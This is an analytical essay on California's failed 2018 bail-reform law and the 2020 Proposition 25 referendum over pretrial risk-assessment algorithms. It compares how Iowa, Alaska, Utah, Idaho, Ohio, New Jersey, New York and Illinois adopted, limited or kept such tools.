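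Two weeks later, Hertzberg and Bonta replaced the bill's text, as the state association of counties noted in *Administration of Justice Bills of Interest* (2018). (White dates the rewrite to July 2017, but the Judicial Council's letters place it in August 2018.) Unlike the old version, the new one abolished money bail completely. It also gave judges much of the detention power they had asked for.

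| | Bill in 2017 | Law in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | A fallback, at an affordable amount | Abolished |
| Whom a judge may detain | People in the three situations allowed by the constitution | A defendant for whom no release conditions would reasonably assure public safety or a return to court |
| Risk score in a detention decision | The judge may not consider it | A high-risk score puts the person in a group presumed detained |
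| Who makes the assessment | A new county pretrial agency | The courts, or a local agency such as probation |

A judge needed clear and convincing evidence to detain someone, according to the bill digest on CalMatters, also the source of the detention standard's wording. The Appeal reported that people who would start with a presumption against release included those with a high-risk score, anyone charged with a violent felony, anyone convicted of one in the past five years, and anyone on supervised probation. Their lawyers could still argue for release, but the burden was on the defense.

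Positions changed within days. On August 14, Human Rights Watch (2018), which had supported the original bill, wrote that the new one "replaces one harmful system with another". On August 16 the Judicial Council, which had expressed concern in 2017, wrote in support of the bill, noting that it followed the working group's recommendations. The reform groups withdrew their support on August 20, the day the Assembly voted, according to Police Magazine's *Bill to End Cash Bail Passes California Assembly* (2018). The directors of the three ACLU affiliates then announced that the ACLU of California now opposed the bill outright. They objected to "an overly broad presumption of preventative detention" and said the bill would not guarantee a substantial reduction in the number of people held. Some rights groups still supported the bill, including Disability Rights California (2018), which endorsed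 the amended text on the day of the vote.

The Judicial Council and the state's chief probation officers largely drove the late revisions, according to San Jose Inside's *California Ends Money Bail*. Hertzberg defended the revised bill by saying that the version the reformers wanted "did not have the votes". He said he had considered pulling the bill when its coalition broke up. He later told CapRadio that Governor Jerry Brown had set out his conditions for signing.

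The roll call gives this some support. The Assembly passed the bill by 42 votes to 31, according to LegiScan's *CA SB10*, although the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported 41 to 27 on the day. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat chamber, so this one had at most one to spare, even with the support of the judges and the governor. But some members who voted No or did not vote may have been liberals who would have voted for the 2017 text, which the Assembly never voted on. The Senate agreed to the changes by 26 to 12 the next day.

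The bail agents echoed the reformers' objections. The California Bail Agents Association called the bill "the Mass Incarceration Act of 2018", KPBS reported, and its lobbyist complained that the bill would not help poor people or people of color get out of detention. De-Bug, the ACLU and celebrities including John Legend and Kim Kardashian asked Brown to veto the bill, but he signed it on August 28.

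### The petition, and a canal in 1982

The bail industry immediately began collecting signatures for a referendum. When the industry submitted them, the ACLU of Northern California said it would "never support any effort to keep the predatory bail industry in business". Other critics tried to improve the law. In December 2018 a coalition told the Judicial Council that its draft rules for carrying out the law "must be substantially modified", in comments published by the AI Now Institute (2018). The petition qualified on January 16, 2019, and the council suspended its work on the rules, according to a council notice copied in LittleSis' *SB 10*.

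The council went ahead with risk assessment pilot programs while the law was on hold, and JusticeLA, an umbrella group of reformers in Los Angeles, protested outside its offices. The columnist Dan Walters described the dispute in CalMatters' *A strange bedfellows alliance on bail*. He asked Color of Change, a member of the coalition, whether it would back the bail agents' referendum. Its representative said the group did not want the law to take effect, but stopped short of endorsing the campaign against it.

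Walters compared the bail law to the peripheral canal, a project from Brown's first period as governor to carry water around the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta. Environmental groups and San Joaquin Valley farmers both opposed the canal, for very different reasons. The legislature approved it anyway, the two groups joined forces for a referendum, and in 1982 voters rejected it by about two to one. Walters concluded that Brown had twice broken an unwritten rule of California politics that major changes need broad support from the interests they affect.

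The comparison holds for procedure, since in both cases the governor got a bill through over objections from opposite sides, and a referendum then combined those objections into a single No vote. But farmers and environmentalists worked as allies in 1982, while most of the bail reformers kept away from the bail agents. Two defeats also can't establish a rule, because that would require counting the laws that survived similar opposition.

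### Yes, and the two cases for No

By 2020 the bill's 2017 sponsors disagreed about Proposition 25. Californians for Safety and Justice, the SEIU, the Western Center and the Anti-Recidivism Coalition supported it, while De-Bug opposed it. The ACLU's three California affiliates had all opposed the bill in 2018, but they split over the proposition. The Southern California affiliate opposed it, denouncing "racist algorithms", as HuffPost reported, and the Northern California affiliate was neutral. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Piedmont Exedra's *What the failure of Prop. 25 means for racial justice in California* (2020) gave the San Diego affiliate's 2020 position.

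Supporters of Proposition 25 argued mostly against money bail. *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25*, published in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, was signed by the president of Californians for Safety and Justice, a district attorney and a mental health advocate. They wrote that about 46,000 Californians were in local jails awaiting trial or sentencing because they could not afford bail, at a cost of $5 million a day. They added that innocent people were pleading guilty to get home, while rich people accused of violent crimes could buy their release. In a rebuttal to opponents, an advocate from the Western Center and two cosigners insisted that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions. The Advancement Project, a civil-rights group, also thought the change would particularly help Black defendants, according to JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end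 cash bail* (2020).

Some supporters disliked the tools as much as the opponents did. Sam Lewis, who ran the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, told White that he would prefer a system with no assessment tool but that reformers needed "a base to begin with". He doubted that California would end cash bail in his lifetime if it did not do so then. Bonta accepted that police had over-arrested people in some communities and that this affected the data. He relied on a companion law, Senate Bill 36, which required public validation studies of each tool at least every three years.

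Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that Lewis was wrong about the direction of change. Its researcher John Raphling said that judges under cash bail set amounts they knew people could not pay, and that under the new law they could order detention without naming an amount in nearly every felony case. Whoever controlled the tool could also change the score at which a person counted as high-risk, and so jail more people without changing the law. Probation departments would gain money and authority, which was hard to ask for a few months after police killed George Floyd. Raphling told White that a Yes vote would leave the state stuck with the system for a generation. The JusticeLA coalition said in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2020) that a No vote would give reformers a chance to "roll back a racist system". The coalition wanted community-based pretrial services and no risk assessment.

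The disagreement was partly about facts. Researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California applied the new rules to arrests in 2015 and estimated that about 142,500 people held on misdemeanor charges would have gone home within 12 hours. About 3,000 people accused of felonies, who had bailed out within a few hours, would have waited up to 36 hours for an assessment. The researchers expected more Black and Latino people to get out sooner, but did not expect the law to correct inequities in arrests and bookings. These estimates favor the Yes side, but they don't show how many people accused of felonies would have stayed in jail until trial once judges had the new power. That was much of what worried Human Rights Watch, and KPFA's *Reform groups and prison abolitionists diverge on California's Prop 25* called it "the open question".

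The ACLU of Northern California stayed out for a different reason. It called the law "deeply flawed" but warned that repeal, "due to legal and political reasons", could make it much harder to pass a better one. The affiliate was weighing whether to hold out for a better law, as discussed in the previous section, and evidently thought the chance of getting one later was low. Raphling and JusticeLA thought the chance was higher, but they also considered the new system worse than cash bail, so their opposition did not depend on getting a better law.

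The bail industry and the police also argued that the law would let out too many people. More than two dozen sheriffs opposed it. During the pandemic, emergency orders had cut bail to zero for some offenses, and Don Barnes, the sheriff of Orange County, said that 31 percent of the people released under them in his county had committed new crimes. He gave no comparison with people who had paid bail, so the figure can't show that abolishing bail increases crime. The Yes side replied that zero bail was a temporary health measure unrelated to the law.

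### The industry's use of the bias critique

The official argument against Proposition 25 combined all of these objections. It opened with the right to bail, and the first reason it listed, in capitals, was that the law would be "more biased against minorities and the poor". The signers then raised public safety, cost and crowded courts. They were Alice Huffman, president of the California NAACP; Christine Ward of the Crime Victims Alliance; and Quentin Kopp, a retired judge. Huffman wrote that computer models might be good for recommending songs and movies, but that using them to decide who leaves jail had harmed communities of color.

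Reformers could agree with nearly every word of that passage, but not with the signers' other claims, that money bail "works well at almost no cost to taxpayers" and that the new law would make zero bail permanent. Human Rights Watch expected the same law to put more people in jail. The two predictions can't both be right about the total number of people jailed, but a voter who believed either one had a reason to vote No.

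The guide identified Huffman by her NAACP title. She also owned a consulting firm, AC Public Affairs, and the bail industry's campaign paid it $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California NAACP leader to step down amid conflict-of-interest criticism* (2020). The campaign was one of five ballot campaigns that paid the firm about $1.7 million in total that year. Opponents of a tax increase on business property paid the most, $740,000, and landlords and others fighting rent control paid $620,000.

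Huffman denied any conflict of interest. She said she worked only with campaigns the state NAACP had already endorsed, and that endorsements required a majority vote of its board. Darrell Goode, who led the NAACP's Santa Monica-Venice branch, said he had asked for minutes showing how the board voted but could not get them. He asked the national organization to investigate. Huffman announced after the election that she would step down, citing her health.

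The payment changes what voters could infer from the NAACP's name in the guide, which did not mention that the group's president had a financial reason to help. It does not show that the bias critique was insincere or wrong. Human Rights Watch, De-Bug and the Southern California ACLU made the same criticism while condemning the bail industry, and more than 100 organizations had made it two years earlier.

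The campaign money also shows how separate the two opposition campaigns were. Through October 14, 2020, the California Secretary of State (2020) recorded $13,446,871 in contributions for Yes and $10,181,122 for No. All of the recorded No money went to two committees. The American Bail Association sponsored one, which raised more than $9.8 million. An insurance agency and another firm sponsored the other, Citizens for Equal Justice for All, which raised $346,500. The reformers had their own small committee, which KPFA described as "not bankrolled by the bail industry". Lex Steppling, one of its leaders, reacted to the result with more relief than celebration. SPUR (2020), a civic research group, wrote in its voter guide that reform groups had chosen to "align with the bail bond industry". Both groups did want a No vote, but the evidence otherwise fits separate campaigns, with Huffman as the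 main exception.

The Yes side had more money and fewer donors. By White's count, Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, and his wife Connie had given $6 million through various entities. John Arnold, whose foundation had developed the PSA, gave $5 million, and his political committee gave another $500,000. Opponents could therefore say that the tool's creator was funding the campaign to make such tools mandatory, while the Yes side could say the bail insurers were paying to keep bail.

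### Whether the reformers decided the result

Voters rejected the law by 9,358,226 to 7,232,380, or 56.4 percent to 43.6, according to the certified count in the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020). The law would have survived if 1,062,924 of the No voters, about one in nine, had voted Yes, or if 2,125,847 of them, more than one in five, had skipped the question. A reform group that persuaded its followers to vote Yes would therefore have had twice the effect of one that only persuaded them to abstain.

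Left-leaning voters certainly made up at least one in nine No voters. Of the 17,785,151 Californians who voted in the election, 11,110,250 chose Joe Biden for president. Even if everyone else had opposed Proposition 25, they would have cast only about 6.7 million No votes, so at least 2.7 million must have come from Biden voters. Nearly 10.3 million people also voted against Proposition 20, a measure on the same ballot to restrict parole and allow felony sentences for some lesser crimes. By the same arithmetic, at least 1.87 million people rejected both tougher punishment and the bail law.

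These figures are minimums, and the real numbers are probably much higher. But they don't show why those voters chose No. A Biden voter might have thought the algorithm was racist, liked cash bail, believed the sheriffs, or found the question confusing.

The county results offer a weak test of whether local campaigning affected the vote. Yes won in 10 of the 58 counties, nine of them in or near the San Francisco Bay Area and the northern coast, where the local ACLU affiliate was neutral. In Los Angeles County, where the local affiliate and JusticeLA campaigned for No, Yes lost with 45.3 percent. The Bay Area is more liberal, which might be the whole explanation, but the vote on Proposition 20, which proposed tougher punishment, gives a rough way to allow for that. In Los Angeles, 65.5 percent voted against Proposition 20, slightly more than in Contra Costa (64.8) or Santa Clara (63.7). Yes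 on the bail law won 50.8 percent in Contra Costa and 52.6 percent in Santa Clara, which was 5.5 and 7.3 points more than in Los Angeles.

This pattern is consistent with the southern reformers having moved some votes, but it could also reflect regional differences in advertising, in how many families had used a bail agent, or in opinion about computers. Santa Clara County voted Yes even though Silicon Valley De-Bug, which is based there, had published *Those Who Fight for Pretrial Justice Say No to Prop 25* (2020) a week before the election.

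Polls don't settle the matter either. *Tabulations from a September 2019 Survey of California Likely Voters* (DiCamillo, 2019) found 39 percent for keeping the law, 32 percent for repealing it and 29 percent undecided. The Los Angeles Times published these figures. If few people changed their minds, most of the undecided voted No. They had a year to hear the reformers' objections, but they also heard the industry's advertising and news about zero bail. Only a survey of No voters' reasons could separate the effects of these influences, and the people who explained the result afterwards did not cite one.

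Both sides explained the law's defeat in ways that suited them. *Current Status of Risk Assessments* (2021), a bail-industry blog post, argued that voters wanted to keep their right to money bail and did not want a computer deciding who went home. A police lobbyist believed the law had not been well thought out. The Yes side blamed the split among civil-rights groups, the measure's wording and its place at the bottom of the ballot. It also blamed a year of controversy over the algorithms, during which the Pretrial Justice Institute turned against them after promoting them for years.

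The ballot's length seems a poor explanation for Proposition 25's defeat. Only about 100,000 fewer people voted on it than on Proposition 24, the privacy measure just above it, which passed with 56.2 percent. Hertzberg's account is also doubtful. He saw a divide between people who had gone through the compromises of 2017 and 2018 and "a new batch of doubters" who arrived in 2020, but De-Bug and the Southern California ACLU had sponsored the original bill and opposed the final one before Brown signed it.

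The reformers may have decided the vote, but nobody seems to have shown that they did. Although their own campaign was small, their argument reached far more people because the industry printed it in every voter guide and had the money to repeat it. The industry might have kept using that argument even if every reform group had supported a Yes vote.

### What came after the No

Raphling thought the legislature could no longer pass a copy of Senate Bill 10 but could take up a larger overhaul. Hertzberg told CapRadio this was unlikely, because a lost referendum leaves lawmakers little room to act. He was considering smaller steps, such as consumer protections for people who buy bail bonds, but his bill to provide them had already stalled. Another idea was to standardize and lower bail schedules, and even the head of a bail agents' association said his industry might accept that.

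Hertzberg's forecast has proved more accurate. California still had cash bail in 2026, and the largest changes since the vote have come from its Supreme Court. They began with the case of Kenneth Humphrey, an elderly man accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne, who had spent nearly a year in jail because he could not pay bail. His challenge did not depend on the referendum and was already before the court when Californians voted. In March 2021, the justices ruled in *In re Humphrey* that courts could not keep people in jail solely because they could not afford bail.

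The ruling seems to have changed little at first. The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State's Bail System?* (2026) describes a 2024 report from the UCLA School of Law that found no evidence of a smaller pretrial jail population, lower bail or shorter jail stays. Judges often said they had considered what a defendant could pay, but still set a high amount and called it the least restrictive way to protect the public.

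According to the privacy group EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), parts of the state already used the algorithms in 2020, and Proposition 25 would have made them mandatory. Voters rejected the measure, which would also have abolished cash bail. By 2026 all 58 trial courts had a risk assessment algorithm, and California still had cash bail.

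Gerald Kowalczyk's case shows how the two can work together. In January 2021 he was homeless and used a credit card he had found on the ground to buy a $7 cheeseburger in San Mateo County. He had more than 60 earlier convictions and a long history of breaking release conditions, and the risk assessment put him in the highest category. A judge set bail at $75,000. When he asked for lower bail, the judge refused and withdrew it altogether. He spent six months in jail and pleaded no contest to a misdemeanor.

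On April 30, 2026, the state Supreme Court used his case to decide when judges may detain someone at all. *Supreme Court limits limits on bail* (Horvitz & Levy, 2026) explains that the court had avoided part of that question in Humphrey's case because two sections of the state constitution seemed to conflict. The justices unanimously limited detention without bail to the charges listed in the constitution, mostly serious violent offenses. Everyone else is entitled to bail, generally in an amount that is "reasonably attainable" for that person. Courts must now first check whether the charge is on the list, according to *California Supreme Court Limits Money Bail for Nonviolent Charges* (Sharman, 2026).

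These rules are close to the 2017 bill, which also limited detention to the constitutional categories and otherwise allowed money bail only at a level the person could afford. The reformers who held out have won, on paper, much of what they lost in the August 2018 amendments. The Bail Project, which in 2020 had called Senate Bill 10 "a cure that is worse than the problem", welcomed the decision in *The Kowalczyk Ruling Is a Warning to Courts*.

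This is harder to credit to the No vote, because the court was interpreting the constitution and could have done so whichever way the referendum went. If Yes had won, the court might have used the same reasoning to strike down the law's wider detention power, since approving a statute by referendum doesn't amend the constitution. California might then have had narrow detention and no cash bail, which is what many of the reformers wanted. Or a case like Kowalczyk's might never have reached the court in that form, and judges might have used the new power for years. In any event, the delay harmed people who could not pay bail between 2020 and 2026.

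The reformers have not won the rest of their program. Neither ruling abolished bail companies or banned risk scores, and JusticeLA's community-run pretrial services have not replaced the probation departments. Even the new limits on detention depend on trial judges. Three weeks after the decision, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026) said many of its clients were now in jail unlawfully. Joshua Martin, a prosecutor in the county that charged Kowalczyk, said his office would follow the ruling, but courts still had to work out what counts as attainable bail and what proof to require from people who say they can't pay.

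## Comparing states that dropped, limited or kept pretrial algorithms

In California, critics from opposite sides opposed the same algorithm and it was defeated, but one case isn't enough to tell how often opposition from both sides is the reason a tool fails. Between 2018 and 2021, Iowa, Alaska and Utah turned against a pretrial risk assessment tool, or the bail law around it, without a referendum. Republicans led the reversal in all three states. The ACLU affiliate opposed the reversal in Alaska and backed a milder alternative in Utah.

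### Which states had a tool

In *The liberal dream of smart detention?* (2022), political scientists Wenzelburger and König asked why some states use a pretrial algorithm statewide and others don't. They recorded whether each of the 50 states had one in each year from 2000 to 2020, for a total of 1,050 combinations of state and year. An algorithm was in use in 105 of them, or 10 percent (the article says 7), starting with Virginia in 2003. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of having an algorithm when the others are held constant.

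States under more financial pressure were more likely to have a tool, including those that spent more per resident on police and corrections, carried more public debt or had more prisoners. States near others that already had a tool were also more likely to have one. The coefficient on the share of neighbors with a tool is about 8.5, so a state where a quarter of the neighbors had one had roughly eight times the odds of a state where no neighbors did. States with high violent crime were less likely to have a tool.

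Party mattered too, though less than debt, spending or geography. A Democratic governor multiplied the odds by about 2.3. But Wenzelburger and König found that this effect depended on who ran the legislature. Their coefficients imply these odds, relative to a state with a Republican governor where Democrats do not control both chambers:

| Governor | Democrats control both chambers | Relative odds of having a tool |
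|---|---|---|
| Republican | No | 1 |
| Democrat | No | 1.3 |
| Republican | Yes | 0.2 |
| Democrat | Yes | 2.1 |

The ratio of 1.3 is too close to 1 to count as a difference. Full Democratic control roughly doubles the odds of bringing in a tool, but the odds are lowest under a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature, so Democratic legislators did not bring in tools on their own.

The study measures whether a state has a tool, not whether it adopts one. If a Republican governor introduces a tool and a Democrat inherits it, every later year counts toward the Democratic total. The 105 cases also come from a fairly small number of states observed over long periods. Wenzelburger and König did not give each state its own baseline, because that would have dropped every state that never had a tool. Lasting differences between states could therefore account for part of the pattern, though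 the results were much the same when they allowed for regional differences. They counted only statewide tools, which leaves out states where counties ran their own, as many did in California.

Wenzelburger and König think Democrats supported the tools as a way to release people who had not been convicted of anything, while Republicans mainly wanted to save money. The ACLU recommended risk assessment in 2011 as a check on racially biased decisions, but changed its position after reports that the tools might discriminate. If this is right, the tools began with the support of an unlikely coalition, which Republicans might leave over crime and civil-liberties groups might leave over bias or detention.

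### Politicization in Iowa

In an earlier study, *When Politicization Stops Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, König and Wenzelburger (2021) examined three states that had halted or heavily restricted a tool. They concluded that politicization was central and mattered more than the tools' technical properties and performance. Once a tool became an issue in high-level politics, people publicly linked it to secrecy, unfairness and danger, and politicians found it safer to keep the existing system. Their incentives favor this choice because opponents can blame them for a crime by someone the tool helped to release, while few people notice a low-risk defendant who stays in jail.

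The study can't show how often a tool stays in use after a public fight, because all three states had restricted theirs, but it fits Iowa well. Polk County, which includes Des Moines, began using the PSA on January 16, 2018, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Polk County Begins Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2018). Woodbury and Scott counties started at about the same time. That spring Gary Worthan, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on the justice budget, added language to a spending bill to end the pilot.

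Worthan complained that legislators were "not privy to the computer program", Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported. That objection was weak against the PSA, whose nine factors were public. *Reynolds veto spares Polk County justice reform program* (2018), an article on the Iowa politics site Bleeding Heartland, reported that he had also "talked to people in the bail bonds business" who opposed the tool. House Democrats tried to save the pilot and lost. One of them, Mary Wolfe, argued that people released through the PSA often had more supervision than people who had paid a bail agent.

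Governor Kim Reynolds, also a Republican, vetoed Worthan's language in June. But she told executive agencies to stop taking part in the pilot after December 31, including the Department of Corrections, which judges relied on for the data behind each score. The pilot had been due to run through 2019, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*. A few months in, Scott County judges had followed the PSA's recommendation 35 percent of the time. The shorter timeline also reduced the research on the pilot, Iowa Public Radio noted.

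Iowa's politicians ended the state's pilot of a pretrial algorithm before they could know how well it worked. Kentucky kept its tool even though Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found little or no effect on incarceration there. Performance therefore doesn't explain either decision. An unlikely coalition doesn't explain Iowa's decision either, because the recorded opposition came from Republicans and bail companies, while Democrats defended the pilot.

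### Alaska's backlash over crime

Alaska went further than Iowa, both in adopting a tool and in turning against it. A 2016 law, Senate Bill 91, cut many criminal penalties and tied release before trial to a risk score. The state commissioned its own tool, which courts began using on January 1, 2018. An *Alaska Justice Forum* article that Millett attached to a bill (*Sponsor Statement House Bill 335*) explains how the tool worked. Researchers built it from 19,188 past cases. It scored the risk of missing court on a scale of up to 8 points and the risk of a new arrest on a scale of up to 10, and the state used whichever put the person in the higher risk category.

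The PSA only advises a judge, but in Alaska, for some charges, a low-risk score alone required judges to release a defendant without bail payment. In 2018 Charisse Millett, a Republican representative, proposed letting judges weigh the score alongside other information. Her supporting documents included a local television report headlined "California felon a no-show in court after mandatory release". Police had charged the woman after a midday gunfight outside an Anchorage mall, and she had since missed two court dates.

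The case exposed a defect in the tool, which excluded criminal records from other states because of FBI security rules. Any convictions in California would therefore have added nothing to her score. Judges could usually consider such records themselves, but not when release was mandatory. König and Wenzelburger's conclusion about technical properties needs some qualification, because this gap in the data helped produce the kind of story that makes a tool a political liability.

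Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, campaigned for governor on a promise to repeal Senate Bill 91, which critics blamed for a rise in crime. He signed its replacement, House Bill 49, on July 8, 2019 (Anchorage Daily News, *Gov. Dunleavy signs legislation to repeal, replace the crime reform measure*, 2019). Wenzelburger and König date Alaska's change to 2019 in one place and 2020 in another. The correct year is 2019, because the bail provisions applied to offenses from July 1, 2019, according to the Alaska Department of Law's legal review of the bill, *HB 49* (2019).

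House Bill 49 kept the algorithm but separated it from the release decision, so "repeal" is also too strong a word for what happened to it. The law also made it easier for judges to refuse release without money bail, because they now had to find only that refusing was more likely than not to be necessary. For the most serious charges, courts would start by presuming that the defendant was dangerous and unlikely to appear.

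Legislators from both parties agreed on this, and the committee that settled the final text approved it unanimously, according to the minutes in the Alaska State Legislature's *Conference Committee on HB 49* (2019). The agreed terms said that a court "shall consider" the assessment if one was available, though Senator Mike Shower said judges would not have to use it and Senator Shelley Hughes said it would have "no weight or power or authority". The committee had considered a peer review of the tool but dropped the idea as too complicated. Like Iowa's politicians, its members decided without waiting for the evidence, voting about six weeks before a university study of the tool was due.

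The bill was bipartisan, but the coalition behind it wasn't an unlikely one. Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic senator on the committee, called it a "tough on crime" bill, so the two parties wanted much the same thing, and fear of crime is enough to explain what Alaska did. The ACLU of Alaska opposed the bill, arguing that the new presumption violated the right to bail and the presumption of innocence.

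The ACLU's California affiliates had also objected to wider detention, but California's law relied on an algorithm, while Alaska's reduced an algorithm's influence. This suggests that the affiliates cared at least as much about how many people judges could jail as about the use of algorithmic scores.

### Utah's repeal and replacement

The first dispute in Utah was over who had the authority to introduce an algorithm. The state courts planned to start using the PSA in November 2017 without a new law. Legislators were already following challenges to New Jersey's bail system, and Paul Ray, a Republican representative, compared the tool to "a FICO score for criminals", according to KSL's *Bail risk assessments raise concerns among Utah lawmakers, bondsmen*. Ray told radio station KUER that the legislature should decide release policy. He also worried that without bail agents, sheriffs would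 have to track down people who missed court.

The leaders of both chambers asked the courts to wait, pointing out that legislatures had authorized similar changes in eight other states. Chief Justice Matthew Durrant agreed to a pause, but said the bail industry had given lawmakers "misinformation", as reported in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah judges want to know more about defendants before they set bail* (2017). The right was divided. In January 2018 the Libertas Institute (2018), a libertarian group in Utah, published a poll in which most voters supported risk assessments, although the group was campaigning for pretrial reform. Ray never introduced the bill he had promised to ban the tool, and the courts went ahead that year, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah courts quietly rolled out a new way to set a suspect's bail* (2018).

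A separate bail law, House Bill 206, followed in 2020. Sponsored by Stephanie Pitcher, a Democrat and a prosecutor, it required judges to use the least restrictive conditions that would protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. If they set bail, they had to consider what the person could pay. *Legal research concerning bail reform and repeal of HB206* (Rogers, Killian and Fellows, 2021), a memo by the legislature's lawyers, does not list a mandatory risk score among the law's main changes. The courts' governing council wrote the tool into a new bail schedule in August 2020, according to Cedar City News' *Sweeping bail reform measures in Utah raise questions of risk, public safety* (2020).

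The law took effect in October 2020 and lasted about seven months. The Utah Sheriffs' Association and Mike Schultz, the House majority whip, led the campaign for repeal, as described by Cohen (2021), in *Utah's Hard-Won Bail Reforms Are in Jeopardy*. They said the law was freeing violent people but had no credible data to show it. They also blamed it for token bail amounts that courts had in fact introduced to keep jails less crowded during the pandemic. The governor signed the repeal on March 24, 2021, according to the official record, the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 220 Pretrial Detention Amendments* (2021). (Cohen's article gives March 31.)

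The bail industry's role is less clear. It had lobbied heavily against the 2020 law, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Utah attorneys slam bill to repeal bail reform*, but kept quiet during the repeal. Troy Rawlings, a Republican county prosecutor who opposed repeal, told Cohen that the industry was using sheriffs as "surrogates". He offered no proof, and the sheriffs had their own reasons to support repeal, including the extra work that Ray had predicted.

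Utah also had critics on the left, and some of their complaints resembled those of Human Rights Watch in California. Ben Aldana, a public defender, saw judges hold more people without bail after the law took effect, even for low-level offenses. The founders of a Salt Lake bail fund objected to burdensome release conditions. But the fund opposed repeal, while Aldana and the ACLU of Utah supported a bill that would have kept the law and guaranteed detention hearings.

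Left-wing critics in Utah had choices that their counterparts in California lacked. Utah's law was already operating, and the bail fund could see that bail amounts had fallen. Critics could also ask the legislature for better hearings without restoring the old system, while Californians could only vote Yes or No. The bill to amend Utah's law failed, but it gave the left a reason to stay out of the sheriffs' campaign.

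Some of these opponents later worked together to write a replacement. In November 2021, associations of sheriffs, prosecutors, defense lawyers and bail agents spoke in favor of a compromise, House Bill 2003, which passed the House 71 to 0 and the Senate 26 to 1 (Shenefelt, 2021, *Bail reform is back*). It called for individual reviews of risk and ability to pay but kept money bail available. Bail companies could accept it because it would not abolish them.

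The legislative record suggests that Utah's pretrial tool came from the courts in 2018 and that the law the state later repealed did not create it. Wenzelburger and König instead say Utah introduced a tool in 2020, repealed it in early 2021 and then restored it. The scores were still in use in 2024, when the Utah Legislature's *Criminal Justice Amendments* (2024) set rules for algorithms and risk scores in pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. The same law requires the courts to collect data on pretrial scores.

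### Limits set in Idaho and Ohio

Idaho addressed the complaint about secrecy that Worthan had made in Iowa, but did not ban the tools. House Bill 118, enacted in 2019, opens the data and records behind a pretrial tool to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants can see the calculations behind their own scores, and a company can't withhold information in a criminal case by calling it a trade secret.

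Greg Chaney, the Republican who sponsored Idaho's law, originally proposed barring any tool until tests had shown that it was free of bias against protected groups, a demand that usually comes from civil-rights organizations. The final law dropped that condition. Wenzelburger and König list Idaho among the states that halted a rollout, but the law lets courts use any tool that meets its terms. Of the states considered here, Idaho came closest to combining the left's and the right's objections to the algorithm itself. The two sides can agree on transparency more easily than on repeal, because transparency doesn't require them to say what should replace the tool.

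Ohio's Supreme Court removed a proposed requirement to use a risk assessment tool when it revised the state's bail rules in 2020. Courts could still use one, and Wenzelburger and König note that Ohio had rolled out a tool statewide before any legislation. A court rule involves no legislative vote or campaign spending that would show who sided with whom, so Ohio is weak evidence about coalitions. The state's later fight over bail was about crime, and in 2022 voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to consider public safety when they set the amount of bail.

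### Why New Jersey's coalition held

New Jersey made and kept a bargain similar to the one California attempted. In 2014 Republican governor Chris Christie and a Democratic legislature agreed on a law that made risk assessment central to pretrial release. Voters approved a constitutional amendment the same year to permit preventive detention. The ACLU's New Jersey affiliate supported the reform. From January 2017 judges used the PSA across the state and almost stopped setting cash bail. A Republican governor with a Democratic legislature is the least likely combination in Wenzelburger and König's model, but their estimates describe averages.

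Each side got something it would have lost if the deal had collapsed. Christie and the prosecutors gained the power to detain dangerous defendants, which New Jersey's constitution had not previously allowed. Reformers got the near-elimination of cash bail, along with detention hearings and deadlines for bringing jailed defendants to trial. The reformers had accepted the detention power before the law passed, whereas California lawmakers added much of that power to their bill only in the last weeks before passage.

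New Jersey also has no statewide veto referendum, so the bail industry could not put the law on hold with a petition. Opponents of the law went to court instead. In *Holland v. Rosen*, a defendant and a bail insurer argued that the state had to consider money bail before imposing conditions such as house arrest. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2018. It held that the Constitution gives defendants no right to have money bail considered, and that the insurer had no standing to bring the defendant's claims.

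June Rodgers filed a second lawsuit after a man released under the new system was accused of killing her son, Christian, in 2017. She argued that the PSA was a defective product and that its funder, the Arnold Foundation, was liable for it. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of her product-liability claim because the PSA was neither a commercial product nor anything like a physical object, so the state's product-liability law did not apply. The court did not decide whether the tool was accurate.

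The story of Rodgers's son's death was at least as damaging as that of the missed court dates in Alaska, and it directly mentioned the algorithm, but the law survived. Politicization therefore doesn't always stop a tool, at least where both parties have a stake in the wider reform and opponents can't easily force a new vote. Two lawsuits and one state are too little evidence to tell which of these two conditions mattered more.

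### Bail fights without a mandatory algorithm

New York and Illinois changed their bail laws without tying release to a mandatory score, so their experience can show whether bail reform provokes a backlash even without an algorithm. New York's 2019 law ended cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies from January 2020. Courts may use an assessment tool, but the law requires it to be public, validated and free of discrimination. Police, prosecutors and many politicians almost immediately blamed the law for crime, and the legislature narrowed it in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

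Illinois passed a law to abolish cash bail in early 2021, months after California's referendum. Judges may consider a risk score but can't deny release on that basis alone. Sheriffs and prosecutors from many counties sued, and the law took effect in September 2023 only after the state supreme court upheld it. Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers throughout.

The New York fight looks much like Alaska's, even though New York did not require an algorithm. This makes it harder to treat the fights in Alaska and Utah as revolts against automation, because bail reform can attract the same attacks over crime whether or not it relies on a score. Opponents in Iowa targeted the tool itself, while those in Idaho targeted the tool's secrecy and possible bias. Iowa and Idaho are better examples of opposition to an algorithm, but neither involved the mass politics seen in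 California.

California's reformers held out for a better law in 2020, and that hope proved realistic in at least one state. Illinois soon ended cash bail without making a risk score mandatory, although prosecutors there can still ask judges to detain people on certain charges. But Illinois made the change through its legislature, and the bail industry had no statewide veto referendum it could use to block the law.

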